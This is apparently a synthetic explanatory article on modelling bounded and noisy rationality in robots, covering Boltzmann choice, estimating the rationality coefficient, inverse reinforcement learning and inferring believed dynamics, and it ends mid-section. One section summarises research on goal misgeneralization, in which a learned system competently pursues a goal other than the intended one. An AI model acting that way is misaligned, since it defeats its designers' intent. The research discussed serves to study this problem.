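# Modelling bounded and noisy rationality in robots: how observers and the robot itself can interpret its behaviour

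## What it means for a robot to act below its best

Modelling bounded and noisy rationality in robots means describing a robot's imperfect behaviour with a few measurable quantities, such as how many steps ahead it plans or how often it picks an action at random. The subject draws on reinforcement learning (methods by which a machine uses numerical rewards to improve its choices), economics, and the psychology of how people explain one another's conduct. An engineer or a bystander can use these models to work out why a robot did something that looks like a mistake. The robot can also use them to estimate how well it will perform a task.

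### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent observes a state (the facts about the situation that matter for what happens next), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and -3 if the battery runs flat, because someone then has to rescue the robot.

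The objective, or reward function, is the numerical score that the robot is trying to make as large as possible. A policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Rewards add up over a task and chance affects them, so the quantity to maximise is an average total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in essentially this form:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

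Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at each step, R is the reward, T is the last step, and E is the average over random outcomes. The best policy maximizes this expected sum. The action value, or Q-value, is the total reward expected from taking a given action now and acting well afterwards. A robot that knew every action value exactly could follow the best policy by always picking the action with the largest value.

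### The delivery example

A robot has to carry a parcel across an office building. A completed delivery earns a reward of 40, and each step carries a penalty for the battery charge and time it uses. Route A is short but crosses a ramp, which the robot climbs with a true probability of 0.9. If the climb fails, the robot gets no reward and still incurs the penalty for the full route. Route B is longer and always succeeds.

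| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 16 |
| Cost of each step, in order | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 each |
| Total cost | 10 | 16 |
| Chance of delivery | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected reward | 0.9 × 40 − 10 = 26 | 40 − 16 = 24 |

The robot takes B.

Behaviour is suboptimal when it earns less expected reward than the best policy would, judged by the robot's own objective. Taking route B is suboptimal because it loses an expected 2 per trip, about 8 per cent. Because the definition uses expected reward, A is still the right choice beforehand, even on a day when the climb fails and A ends at −10, which is 34 less than B would have earned. A supervisor who likes to keep the ramp clear for wheelchair users may be glad to see the robot take B, but her preference doesn't count unless someone has written it into the robot's objective.

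### Bounded rationality

A loss of 2 does not prove that the robot reasoned badly with the information and computing power it had. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made the same point about people in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory assumed that people know their alternatives and the pay-offs, and can compute which is best. Simon proposed to replace this assumption with a model of rationality that fits the information and computing power real organisms have. He used chess to show how far the two differ. From the middle of a game, there are roughly 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each player. By looking only for clearly won positions, Simon cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100 in both positions he tried.

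Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists the main ways in which a chooser falls short of omniscience: it does not know all the alternatives, it is uncertain about outside events, and it cannot calculate the consequences. A chooser may be unable to calculate the consequences even when its knowledge is complete. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a person who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but still cannot solve it.

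Simon also described a procedure that a limited chooser can carry out, which he called satisficing. The chooser sets a level that would be good enough, searches until an option reaches it, and stops. His example was a house seller who receives offers one at a time and takes the first that meets an acceptance price. A delivery robot that satisfices with a level of 20 would settle for B if it evaluated B first, and would never evaluate A.

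Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited knowledge, time and computation allow. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) applies the idea to present-day AI agents and suggests judging a decision by the information, time and resources the agent had at the time. By that standard, the delivery robot can be suboptimal and boundedly rational at once. If its few trials on the ramp went badly, B is a sensible choice on the evidence it has, even though it loses 2 per trip. Noisy rationality is a model in which better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones still sometimes occur. Under this model, the robot may take B purely by chance, without any reason to prefer it.

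### From parameters to behaviour and back

Each of these limits can enter a mathematical model as a parameter. A forward model calculates the behaviour those parameters produce. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a forward model of a person taking a mug from a robot. The model assumes that the person chooses the grip that is most comfortable at that moment and ignores how awkward it will be to set the mug down on a shelf. The robot can then predict the person's grip for every way it might hold out the mug, and it holds the mug so that the comfortable grip also suits the shelf. The same kind of calculation works for a robot that ignores the later effects of its actions.

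Inverse inference runs the other way, from observed behaviour back to the parameters that could have produced it. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, define the two calculations as a pair. Their forward model F takes a setting and a set of parameters θ, and returns a probability for every possible sequence of observations and actions. For the inverse, the analyst divides θ into a part that she fixes in advance and a part that she wants to learn. She then searches for the values that bring the model's behaviour closest to what she saw:

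θ_learned = the value of θ that minimises the mismatch between the observed behaviour and F(setting, θ_fixed, θ)

What the analyst can learn depends on which parameters she fixes and which she infers. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective, and much of the work in that field assumes that the agent knows its world and optimises without error. Under that assumption, the delivery robot's trip implies that its objective is something other than cheap deliveries, perhaps avoiding ramps. An analyst who instead fixes the objective at its true value and infers the robot's belief about its climbing ability will conclude from the same trip that the robot underestimates that ability. The trip itself gives no reason to prefer either conclusion. Jarrett and colleagues point out that an analyst who assumes nothing about the parameters or the planner can learn nothing useful from behaviour alone,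 and this limit has been formally proved.

### The robot, the observer and the self-model

The phrase "a model of the robot" can mean the machinery that drives the robot, an observer's account of that machinery, or the robot's account of itself, so it can cause confusion.

The machinery is whatever produces route B, such as planning code, learned weights, sensors and motors. An observer rarely sees much of it and makes assumptions about the rest. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called one common way of doing this the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett's observer begins by assuming perfect rationality "and revises downward as circumstances dictate". The parameters in this field can be read as a way to quantify that revision.

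Observers may not all start by assuming that a robot is rational. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that crediting a robot with beliefs and desires differs from expecting it to act sensibly on them. A pedestrian may suppose that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her and still doubt that it will stop. Datteri objects that current experiments mostly measure whether people ascribe a mind to a robot. This leaves open what people expect the robot to do next, which the pedestrian needs to judge before she crosses.

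The self-model is what the robot believes about its own body, its abilities and the effects of its actions, where "believes" means that it stores an estimate and uses it in its calculations. A robot can be wrong about its own body, which is usually counted as part of the environment rather than the agent. Sutton and Barto place a robot's motors, linkages and sensors in the environment because the decision-maker cannot change them at will. Simon had earlier said that part of an animal's environment, such as its top speed, may lie inside its skin. In the ramp example, the true chance of a climb is 0.9, but the robot's stored estimate may be lower, and a supervisor's guess about that estimate may differ again. If the robot plans with its self-model, the self-model is part of the machinery. Some robots have no explicit self-model and act from a learned policy that maps camera images straight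 to motor commands.

### Behaving "as if"

The number that inverse inference produces is part of the observer's description of the robot, and means that the robot behaves as if it had that limit. Jarrett and colleagues, who mainly apply their method to doctors' decisions, say explicitly that they are not using their fitted parameters to make factual claims about what goes on in a clinician's head.

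Suppose a programmer has given the delivery robot a rule against using ramps before noon, and the code contains no probability of climbing. An analyst who watches only the morning trips and fits a believed climbing probability will get a low one. That estimate will predict the next morning's trips well but fail in the afternoon. Fitting finds the closest match within the family of models that the analyst chose, even when the whole family is wrong.

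Economists have long disputed whether a theory's assumptions need to be realistic. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's predictions decide whether it is good enough. Simon replied that this might do if nobody could observe decisions directly, "But we do have microscopes," by which he meant field studies and close observation of people as they decide. His reply is even stronger for robots, because an engineer can often read the stored estimate in the code or logs. When she can, she should treat an as-if parameter as a hypothesis and check it. A bystander who sees only the robot's movements can't do this, and neither, for the most part, can an engineer whose robot runs on a large neural network with no labelled estimate to read. For them the as-if description may be the best one available, and the main reason to trust it or drop it is how well it predicts the robot's behaviour in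 new situations.

### Why the cause matters

A robot with the wrong objective can take the same route as a robot with the right objective and some limitation. The first robot does well by the objective it has, so strictly it is not suboptimal, but that objective differs from the one its designers intended.

Research on learned AI systems makes a similar distinction. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for a system that has the abilities it needs for the intended goal but, in a new setting, behaves in a way consistent with some other goal. If the system lacks those abilities, they call this a capability failure. They also note that several goals can fit the same behaviour.

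The repairs differ, and the wrong one can do harm. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), consider a system that plans using one learned part to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. If the system fails because its predictions are poor, improving them will probably help. If the scoring is biased, better predictions may make matters worse, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more competently. In the delivery case, a technician who corrects a pessimistic self-model to 0.9 will get the robot onto route A. The same correction will not help a robot whose objective contains a large stray penalty for ramps. If the objective contains a bonus for distance covered, left over from an endurance test, a more accurate self-model could help the robot find even longer routes.

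Behaviour sometimes reveals the difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues tested policies in a small grid world with four possible moves. One policy went reliably to the place where the goal had been during training, even after the goal had moved. Another got stuck when the starting position changed. The researchers compared how probable each path would be for a goal-seeking agent and for a device with no goal, and this method classed the first policy as an agent and the second as a device. The method would help less with the delivery robot in the office building, because the robot travels purposefully to the desk by route B whether its objective or its self-model is wrong, and would be classed as an agent in both cases.

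In the running example the robot has the right objective, so something else must explain why it took route B. Its self-model may underestimate its chance of climbing the ramp. It may plan too few steps ahead, because route A's drawbacks come first and its benefits only later. It may be risk-averse and accept a lower expected reward for B's certainty. It may still be learning and have had an unlucky fall in one of its few attempts at the ramp. Or its estimates may be sound and its choice of B a random error, in which case it should take A more often than not.

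## Random error: the noisily rational robot

The usual model of random error in an agent's choices is the Boltzmann rule, named after a formula in physics. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / [ exp(β × Q(a₁)) + exp(β × Q(a₂)) + … ]

Q(a) is the action value, and the sum runs over every available action so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly choices follow value. Routes A and B have values of 26 and 24, and with only two actions the rule reduces to:

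P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (26 − 24)))

| β | Chance of taking route B | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.04 |

At β = 0, the values have no effect and the robot chooses at random. When β is very large, the robot almost always takes the better route, however small its advantage.

Only the gap between the values matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, but multiplying both by 10 makes the gap ten times as large. Suppose an engineer rewrites all the rewards and costs in units a tenth of the size, so that a delivery earns 400 and the gap between the routes becomes 20. If the robot behaves as before, its β must change from 0.5 to 0.05. If the engineer leaves β at 0.5, the model will predict route B on only about one trip in 22,000. We therefore can't tell whether a β of 0.5 is high or low without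 knowing the reward scale, and we can't rank two robots by their β values if their reward scales differ.

### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the underlying idea in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. His choice axiom holds that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Decision Science News, in an account of Luce's career, describes one consequence, the ratio rule. Each option has a positive strength, and the chance of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Setting the strength to exp(β × Q) gives the Boltzmann rule.

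The axiom has an awkward consequence when options are nearly identical. Suppose the building gains a second corridor alongside route B, also worth 24. At β = 0.5, the odds of the robot choosing A over the old corridor must stay at 2.7 to 1, so its chance of going the long way by either corridor rises from 27% to 42%. The robot seems to have no reason to err more often just because its map lists the long way twice.

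Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning adopted the rule because real demonstrations contain mistakes, and an analyst who assumes perfect choice may find no sensible objective that fits them all. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied it to whole driving routes, describing each road by features such as its type, speed limit and turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the trips that drivers made. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most even one, to avoid assuming preferences beyond those the averages imply. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The feature weights absorb β, so it does not appear separately.

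A rule that assigns probabilities to whole routes can disagree with one that assigns them to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch of road. The whole-route rule gives each route a probability of one third. The action rule splits the probability at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The researchers tested both rules on 7,403 trips kept out of the training data, taken from the GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The most likely route under the whole-route rule matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action rule, a small but statistically significant gain. The two rules agree for the delivery robot as long as it commits to a route before it sets off.

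*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also justifies the rule in terms of limited computation, citing a result by Ortega and Braun that Boltzmann choice is the best policy for an agent with a fixed limit on deliberation.

### Estimating β from behaviour

An analyst who knows the action values can estimate β by counting how often the robot takes each action. If the robot takes A on 73 trips out of 100, the value of β that makes this record most probable is ln(73/27) / 2, or about 0.5. The estimate is unreliable when the record is short. If the robot takes A on five trips out of five, the same formula gives an infinite β, which would mean that the robot never errs, but five trips are too few to show that.

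A Bayesian update handles the short record better. The analyst lists the values of β that she considers possible, gives each a prior probability, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that value. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose she considers only 0.5 and 0.1 and thinks them equally likely. The chance of taking A on one trip is 0.731 at β = 0.5 and 0.550 at β = 0.1, so after five trips by route A:

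P(five A | β = 0.5) = 0.731⁵ ≈ 0.209

P(five A | β = 0.1) = 0.550⁵ ≈ 0.050

P(β = 0.5 | five A) = 0.209 / (0.209 + 0.050) ≈ 0.81

The priors are equal, so they cancel. The evidence is moderate, because even the noisier robot would produce this record one time in twenty. If the robot takes B on its sixth trip, the probability of β = 0.5 falls to 0.71.

This assumes that the analyst knows the objective. If she also has to infer it, she cannot separate β from the reward, because the predictions depend only on their product. Doubling every reward while halving β, for example, leaves every prediction unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration task with a known reward.

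Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tried such a calibration on people, most of them simulated, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave each person a known reward, collected demonstrations or comparisons, fitted β, and then used the fitted value to infer rewards not used in the fitting. With very noisy simulated people, the fitted β led to much better inferences than the common default of 1. In a study with seven real participants, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls made hard to give. It made little difference for comparisons between two paths, which the participants judged almost perfectly.

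Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose an analyst sees the delivery robot take route B once and asks how well its true objective explains the trip. If she assumes β = 0.5, the true objective gives the trip a probability of 0.27, and she can keep it as a candidate. If she assumes β = 5, the probability is about 0.00005, and almost any objective that favours B will look better, so she will mistake a slip for a preference.

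According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for inferring rewards require the designer to set β by hand. In the paper's grid-world tests, which used simulated demonstrators ranging from random to optimal, β explained more of the variation in the results as the number of demonstrations grew. Collecting more data therefore does not remove the need to check the assumed value.

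### What a single noise term hides

Under the Boltzmann rule, worse errors are rarer. Suppose the robot can also stay at its dock, which earns 0, 26 less than taking route A. At β = 0.5, the rule predicts that it will stay there on about one in 600,000 trips. This is reasonable if errors come from slightly inaccurate comparisons of value, since a small inaccuracy can reverse the gap of 2 between the routes but not a gap of 26. The rule works poorly if a loose connector keeps the robot at the dock on 2% of trips. Fitting that 2% would require lowering β to about 0.13, and the model would then predict route B on 43% of trips, even if the robot never confuses the two routes.

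One fix is to add errors whose probability doesn't depend on how bad they are. The same survey describes a 2017 model by Christiano and colleagues in which a human labeller follows the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise chooses completely at random. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) models a human demonstrator with one Boltzmann term for the choice of strategy and another for how well the person carries it out. A similar split for the delivery robot would distinguish choosing the wrong corridor from weaving in the correct one.

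The rule also treats errors as independent, so a mistake on one trip doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. Real faults often persist. A smeared camera lens, for example, can send the robot by route B until somebody cleans it. An analyst who counts ten such trips as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too sure of the β she infers. Errors can also become rarer with practice, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration".

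The rule's most serious limitation is that it cannot represent systematic mistakes. It always makes the best action at least as probable as any other, so the probability of route B can never exceed one half. Suppose the robot takes B on five trips out of five because it underestimates its climbing ability. The best-fitting value of β is 0, which describes a robot that chooses at random, and even then the probability of five B trips is only 1 in 32. An observer who assumed that the robot always takes B would predict the next trip better, because the robot makes the same mistake every time.

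A fitted β can still reduce the effect of some systematic errors, because it stops the analyst from trusting the behaviour too much. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with several biases and fitted β without modelling the bias. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards when the simulated people were short-sighted or fixed on the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting helped, modelling the actual bias often worked much better.

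### β as confidence in the model

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) instead treat β as a measure of how well the observer's model explains the behaviour, and call it "model confidence". In their experiments, the observer was a small quadcopter modelling a person walking across a room.

The quadcopter's model assumes the person is walking to a known spot by the most direct path. Each time the quadcopter measures a step, it performs the Bayesian update described above, with about ten candidate values of β instead of two. It then predicts where the person may go next, weighting the prediction from each β by its current probability. The lower β is, the more widely its prediction spreads from the direct path across the floor. A planner rejects any flight path whose estimated chance of collision exceeds 1%.

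Fisac and colleagues add a step between measurements in which the quadcopter moves its probabilities slightly towards equality, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. After fifty trips by route A, an observer of the delivery robot who never discounts old evidence would need to see it take route B 28 times in a row before β = 0.1 again looked more likely than β = 0.5. If she moves her probabilities 10% of the way towards equality after each trip, she needs to see only three trips by route B.

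The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations with the quadcopter to compare the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to the known spot, all three versions did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the quadcopter's map, the version with the updated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the one with the updated β arrived several seconds sooner. A limitation is that the recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, and the model also assumes that people don't.

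The coffee spill shows why "rationality coefficient" can be a misleading name. The walkers had a good reason to turn aside, and the estimate of β fell because the model left that reason out. The same can happen when a person watches a robot. If a cleaner has just mopped the ramp and the delivery robot's sensors detect the water, B may be the better route that day. A supervisor who doesn't know about the water will infer a lower β. That is a good reason for her to rely less on her predictions, but she would be wrong to report that the robot had become erratic.

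*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), by Lu, Bui and colleagues, extends the method to crowded rooms. Their version estimates β and a person's destination together, and runs on a graphics processor at about 125 predictions a second for one person. They tested it on a wheeled robot moving among up to five people, again modelling the people rather than the robot. The robot had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People also changed course in response to the robot, which the model leaves out.

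In most recent uses, too, a robot models a person. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot that shares control with a user applies a Boltzmann model to the user's commands to infer the user's goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) is a rare case in which the modelled motion is the robot's. It proposes collecting robot motions that a person would choose or endorse, then fitting a model to them to estimate which robot motions that person would find predictable. It suggests maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as one way to fit the model.

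### Rationality that varies with the situation

A single β also implies that the agent is equally reliable everywhere. A delivery robot may choose well in a quiet corridor and badly in a crowded lobby where people block its sensors. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function β(s), which gives each state s its own value. Lerner uses it to model people who work alongside robots.

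Letting β vary by state makes the problem of scale worse. In Lerner's model, β(s) multiplies the cost of being in state s, so we cannot tell from one person's behaviour whether that person cares little about a state or merely acts carelessly in it. Lerner proposes observing several people who share an objective but differ in skill, and treating what they have in common as evidence about the objective and their differences as evidence about β(s). The same approach might suit a fleet of robots that run the same reward function on differently worn hardware. The evidence for the method is limited, because Lerner recovered known parameters from simulated agents in a small grid world but did not run the planned experiments on human data.

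Rationality can also depend on time pressure. *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2022) derives a version of the Boltzmann rule in which an abstract decision-maker's noise level depends on how long it has to decide.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one judgement to the next. The modelled agents are human annotators whose preferences are used to train language models, though the researchers simulated the annotators' choices. A separate language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a known cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. The method lowers β for suspect choices, which reduces their influence on training. In one experiment, the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four.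 A model trained with the varying β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, against about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β.

That gain depended on information from outside the choices. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on types of bias that the judging model recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point on types that the judging model recognised barely better than chance. Lowering β makes a suspect choice count for less, but someone or something must first identify the suspect choices.

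### Measuring rationality when the goal is unknown

An observer may not know where a robot is going, and then has no single set of action values against which to judge it. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, deal with this case. Their modelled agent is a simulated traveller in a grid world, neither a person nor a physical robot. For every candidate goal, they compare the cheapest possible route with the cheapest route that includes the moves observed so far, and take the best result:

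rationality measure = the largest value, over all candidate goals, of (cost of the cheapest route) / (cost of the cheapest route that includes the observed moves)

The measure equals 1 if the moves fit an ideal route to at least one goal, and it falls when they are wasteful for every goal. Masters and Sardina set β to this measure raised to a positive power and make the probability of each goal proportional to exp(−β × extra cost). The extra cost is the cost of reaching that goal with all the observed moves minus the cost of reaching it without at least one of them.

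Masters and Sardina developed the measure because an earlier formula, by Ramirez and Geffner, gives odd results when an agent wanders. That formula scores each goal as 1 / (1 + exp(β × extra cost)) and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. While the extra costs are low, the 1 in the denominator keeps the scores fairly close together. Pointless loops add the same extra cost to every goal, so the 1 matters less and the leading goal's rescaled score rises. Masters and Sardina proved that the formula therefore favours the leading goal more strongly as the behaviour becomes uniformly more wasteful.

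In one example, the traveller heads towards one of three goals and then circles the same spot. With β fixed at 0.1, the older formula raises the probability of the leading goal from 0.42 to 0.48 after ten visits to the spot. Under the new formula, with a power of 2, that probability starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.34, close to an even split between the three goals.

For the delivery robot, the lowest-cost route to the desk, route A, has a cost of 10, and route B has a cost of 16. If the desk is the only candidate goal, a full trip by B scores 10/16, or 0.625, and a power of 2 gives β = 0.39. If the observer thinks the robot may be going to a printer partway along route B, the measure stays at 1 until the robot passes the printer. The measure also uses deterministic costs, so it leaves out the one climb in ten that fails. It therefore gives route B a cost 60% higher than route A's, although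 B loses only about 8% of the expected reward.

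## Wrong beliefs about its own body and abilities

A delivery robot that never makes a random error can still take route B on every trip, because its self-model is wrong. A planning robot works with transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. Researchers call these probabilities the dynamics of the task. The robot calculates action values from the dynamics it believes in:

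Q_believed(s, a) = sum over s′ of P_believed(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + V_believed(s′) ]

Here s′ is a possible next state, R is the reward for reaching it, and V_believed is the total reward the robot expects from there on. The robot picks the action with the largest Q_believed, which is the best choice given its beliefs. But the outcome follows the true probabilities, P_true, so that action may still be a bad choice in the building.

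In the delivery example, the robot's choice depends on p, its estimate of its chance of climbing the ramp. It values route A at 40p − 10 and route B at 24.

| Believed chance of climbing | Believed value of A | Route chosen | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14 | B | 24 |
| 0.8 | 22 | B | 24 |
| 0.85 | 24 | either | 24 or 26 |
| 0.9 (true) | 26 | A | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | A | 26 |

The robot switches from route B to the ramp when it believes its chance of climbing the ramp is 0.85. With any lower belief, whether 0.84 or 0.2, it loses 2 per trip. An overconfident robot that believes it always climbs loses nothing here, although it gets 4 less per trip than it expects. A robot that believes its chance is 0.8 gets exactly the 24 it expects from route B and never tries the ramp, so it never gets evidence that its belief is wrong.

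A wrong self-model can also explain behaviour that random error alone cannot. If the robot follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5 but uses the believed values of 22 and 24, it takes B on 73% of trips. With accurate values, it could never take B on more than half of them. An observer who knows β can infer from the 73% that the robot's belief is 0.8. If she assumes β = 1 instead, she infers 0.825 from the same record, and if she assumes β = 0.25, she infers 0.75.

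### Inferring believed dynamics from actions

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a way to make this kind of inference in tasks with many states. It models real and simulated people steering something they did not fully understand. An analyst cannot learn their beliefs by fitting an ordinary predictive model to a record of their behaviour, because the record contains the states that followed each action, not the states they expected.

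The method assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann rule, with β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. The action values come from the believed dynamics:

Q(s, a) = average over s′, under the believed dynamics, of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) ]

V(s) = log [ sum over a of exp(Q(s, a)) ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V is a smoothed version of the largest action value. The believed dynamics fix the action values through these equations, and the action values fix the probability of each action through the Boltzmann rule. The method works back along this chain:

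1. The analyst records people's actions on several tasks whose rewards she knows.
2. She sets up an adjustable function for the action values of each task, and one adjustable model of the believed dynamics that all the tasks share.
3. A computer adjusts all of these together to minimise a cost: −(sum of log P(observed action)) + (ρ/2) × (sum of squared errors in the equation for Q). The first part favours action values that make the observed actions likely. The second part keeps those values consistent with the believed dynamics, and ρ sets how strictly.
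4. She uses the fitted dynamics to interpret the person's actions on new tasks whose rewards she does not know.

Many beliefs can fit the same actions. With only one task, an analyst can explain anything a person does by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues' first remedy is to use several tasks. For the delivery robot, an analyst could vary the value of the parcel. With a parcel worth R, the robot prefers the ramp when p is above 1 − 6/R. If it takes the ramp (A) with a parcel worth 25 and B with one worth 35, its belief must lie between 0.76 and 0.83, provided it makes no random errors. The second remedy is to assume that the person expects only outcomes that some available action could produce, so the person's mistake is to confuse which control does what.

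Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares. They scrambled the users' controls, so that a user who pressed "left" might move down. The method inferred the users' beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew. The second remedy helped when the scrambling was the same across the grid, and had mixed effects when it varied. In another simulation, a user steered an object as if it had no inertia, and kept overshooting the target. The method correctly inferred this mistaken belief.

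In tests on the same grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that users knew the real dynamics, failed to learn their rewards. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when given the users' inferred beliefs about the dynamics. A rival method that estimated rewards and dynamics at the same time beat chance but did much worse than the algorithm given those beliefs.

In the test on real people, twelve participants played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and estimated which settings would make the players' actions most sensible. Game speed mattered most, and the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then built an assistant that calculated, for each key press, where the player expected the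 craft to go and fired whichever thruster would bring the real craft closest to that position. With its help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help even a player who understood the physics perfectly. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much work to use.

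The equations don't assume that the agent is human, so an engineer could use them to infer a robot's self-model. She usually knows the robot's reward function and can set it as many tasks as she likes, which is harder with people. She would still need to know the true dynamics, and the method has handled at most seven parameters in continuous tasks. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs stay fixed and that it chooses nearly as well as those beliefs allow. If the robot's real limitation is a short planning horizon, the method will wrongly attribute its behaviour to its self-model. Such mistakes can be serious when the objective is also unknown. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises proofs that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong inferred objective, and that in tasks with continuous actions a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the inferred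 rewards.

### Beliefs about what the robot cannot see

Reddy and colleagues' users could see the full state of the game, but a robot often can't see the full state of its surroundings. Suppose trolleys sometimes block the ramp, which the robot can't see from the dock. It has to estimate the chance of a blockage from what it last saw and from how long it assumes trolleys stay. If that assumption is wrong, the error in its estimate will change with the time since it last saw the ramp.

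Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) addressed this case in *Inverse Rational Control*, with laboratory animals in mind. Their agent knows the structure of its task but may have the wrong parameter values. It uses Bayes' rule to turn its observations into a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and then chooses almost optimally given that belief. The analyst sees the observations and actions and has to infer the agent's fixed assumptions, changing beliefs and costs.

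The test task has two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. A coloured light on each box unreliably indicates whether the box holds food. Food adds 1 to the reward, pressing the button that opens a box subtracts 0.3, and each move subtracts 0.2. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the simulated agent assumes 0.2 and 0.1.

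Wu and colleagues fitted the model by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two calculations. The first uses the current guess about the agent's assumptions and costs to calculate which beliefs the agent probably held at each moment. The second adjusts the guess to make those beliefs and the observed actions more probable. Each round improves the fit until it reaches a maximum, which may not be the best one overall.

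From 5,000 time steps of data, the method recovered values close to the agent's own. Its estimates of how often food appeared and how long it lasted were too optimistic, but a higher estimated penalty for pressing the button partly offset this. When Wu and colleagues simulated an agent with the fitted values, it used each action about as often as the original agent and waited about as long between presses. The fitted values therefore predict behaviour well, even though they are individually slightly wrong.

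*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous movement, which brings it closer to robotics. The researchers trained agents across the range of possible assumptions, then searched for the assumptions that best explained the recorded behaviour. They, too, tested their method only on a simulated agent whose assumptions they knew.

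### A wrong list of options

A robot can also be wrong about which actions it can take. If the delivery robot's map leaves out the ramp, the robot never evaluates route A, and route B is the best option on its list. An observer can also be wrong about which options the robot had.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) is about the observer's mistake. The observer is a robot arm that models a person teaching it with a joystick. The person's choice set is the set of movements they can demonstrate. The arm's software applies the Boltzmann rule to whole movements, and the sum in the rule runs over the choice set that the software assumes the person has.

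Suppose a novice wants the arm to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of it. If the software assumes the novice could have made any movement, including ones that spill nothing, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee.

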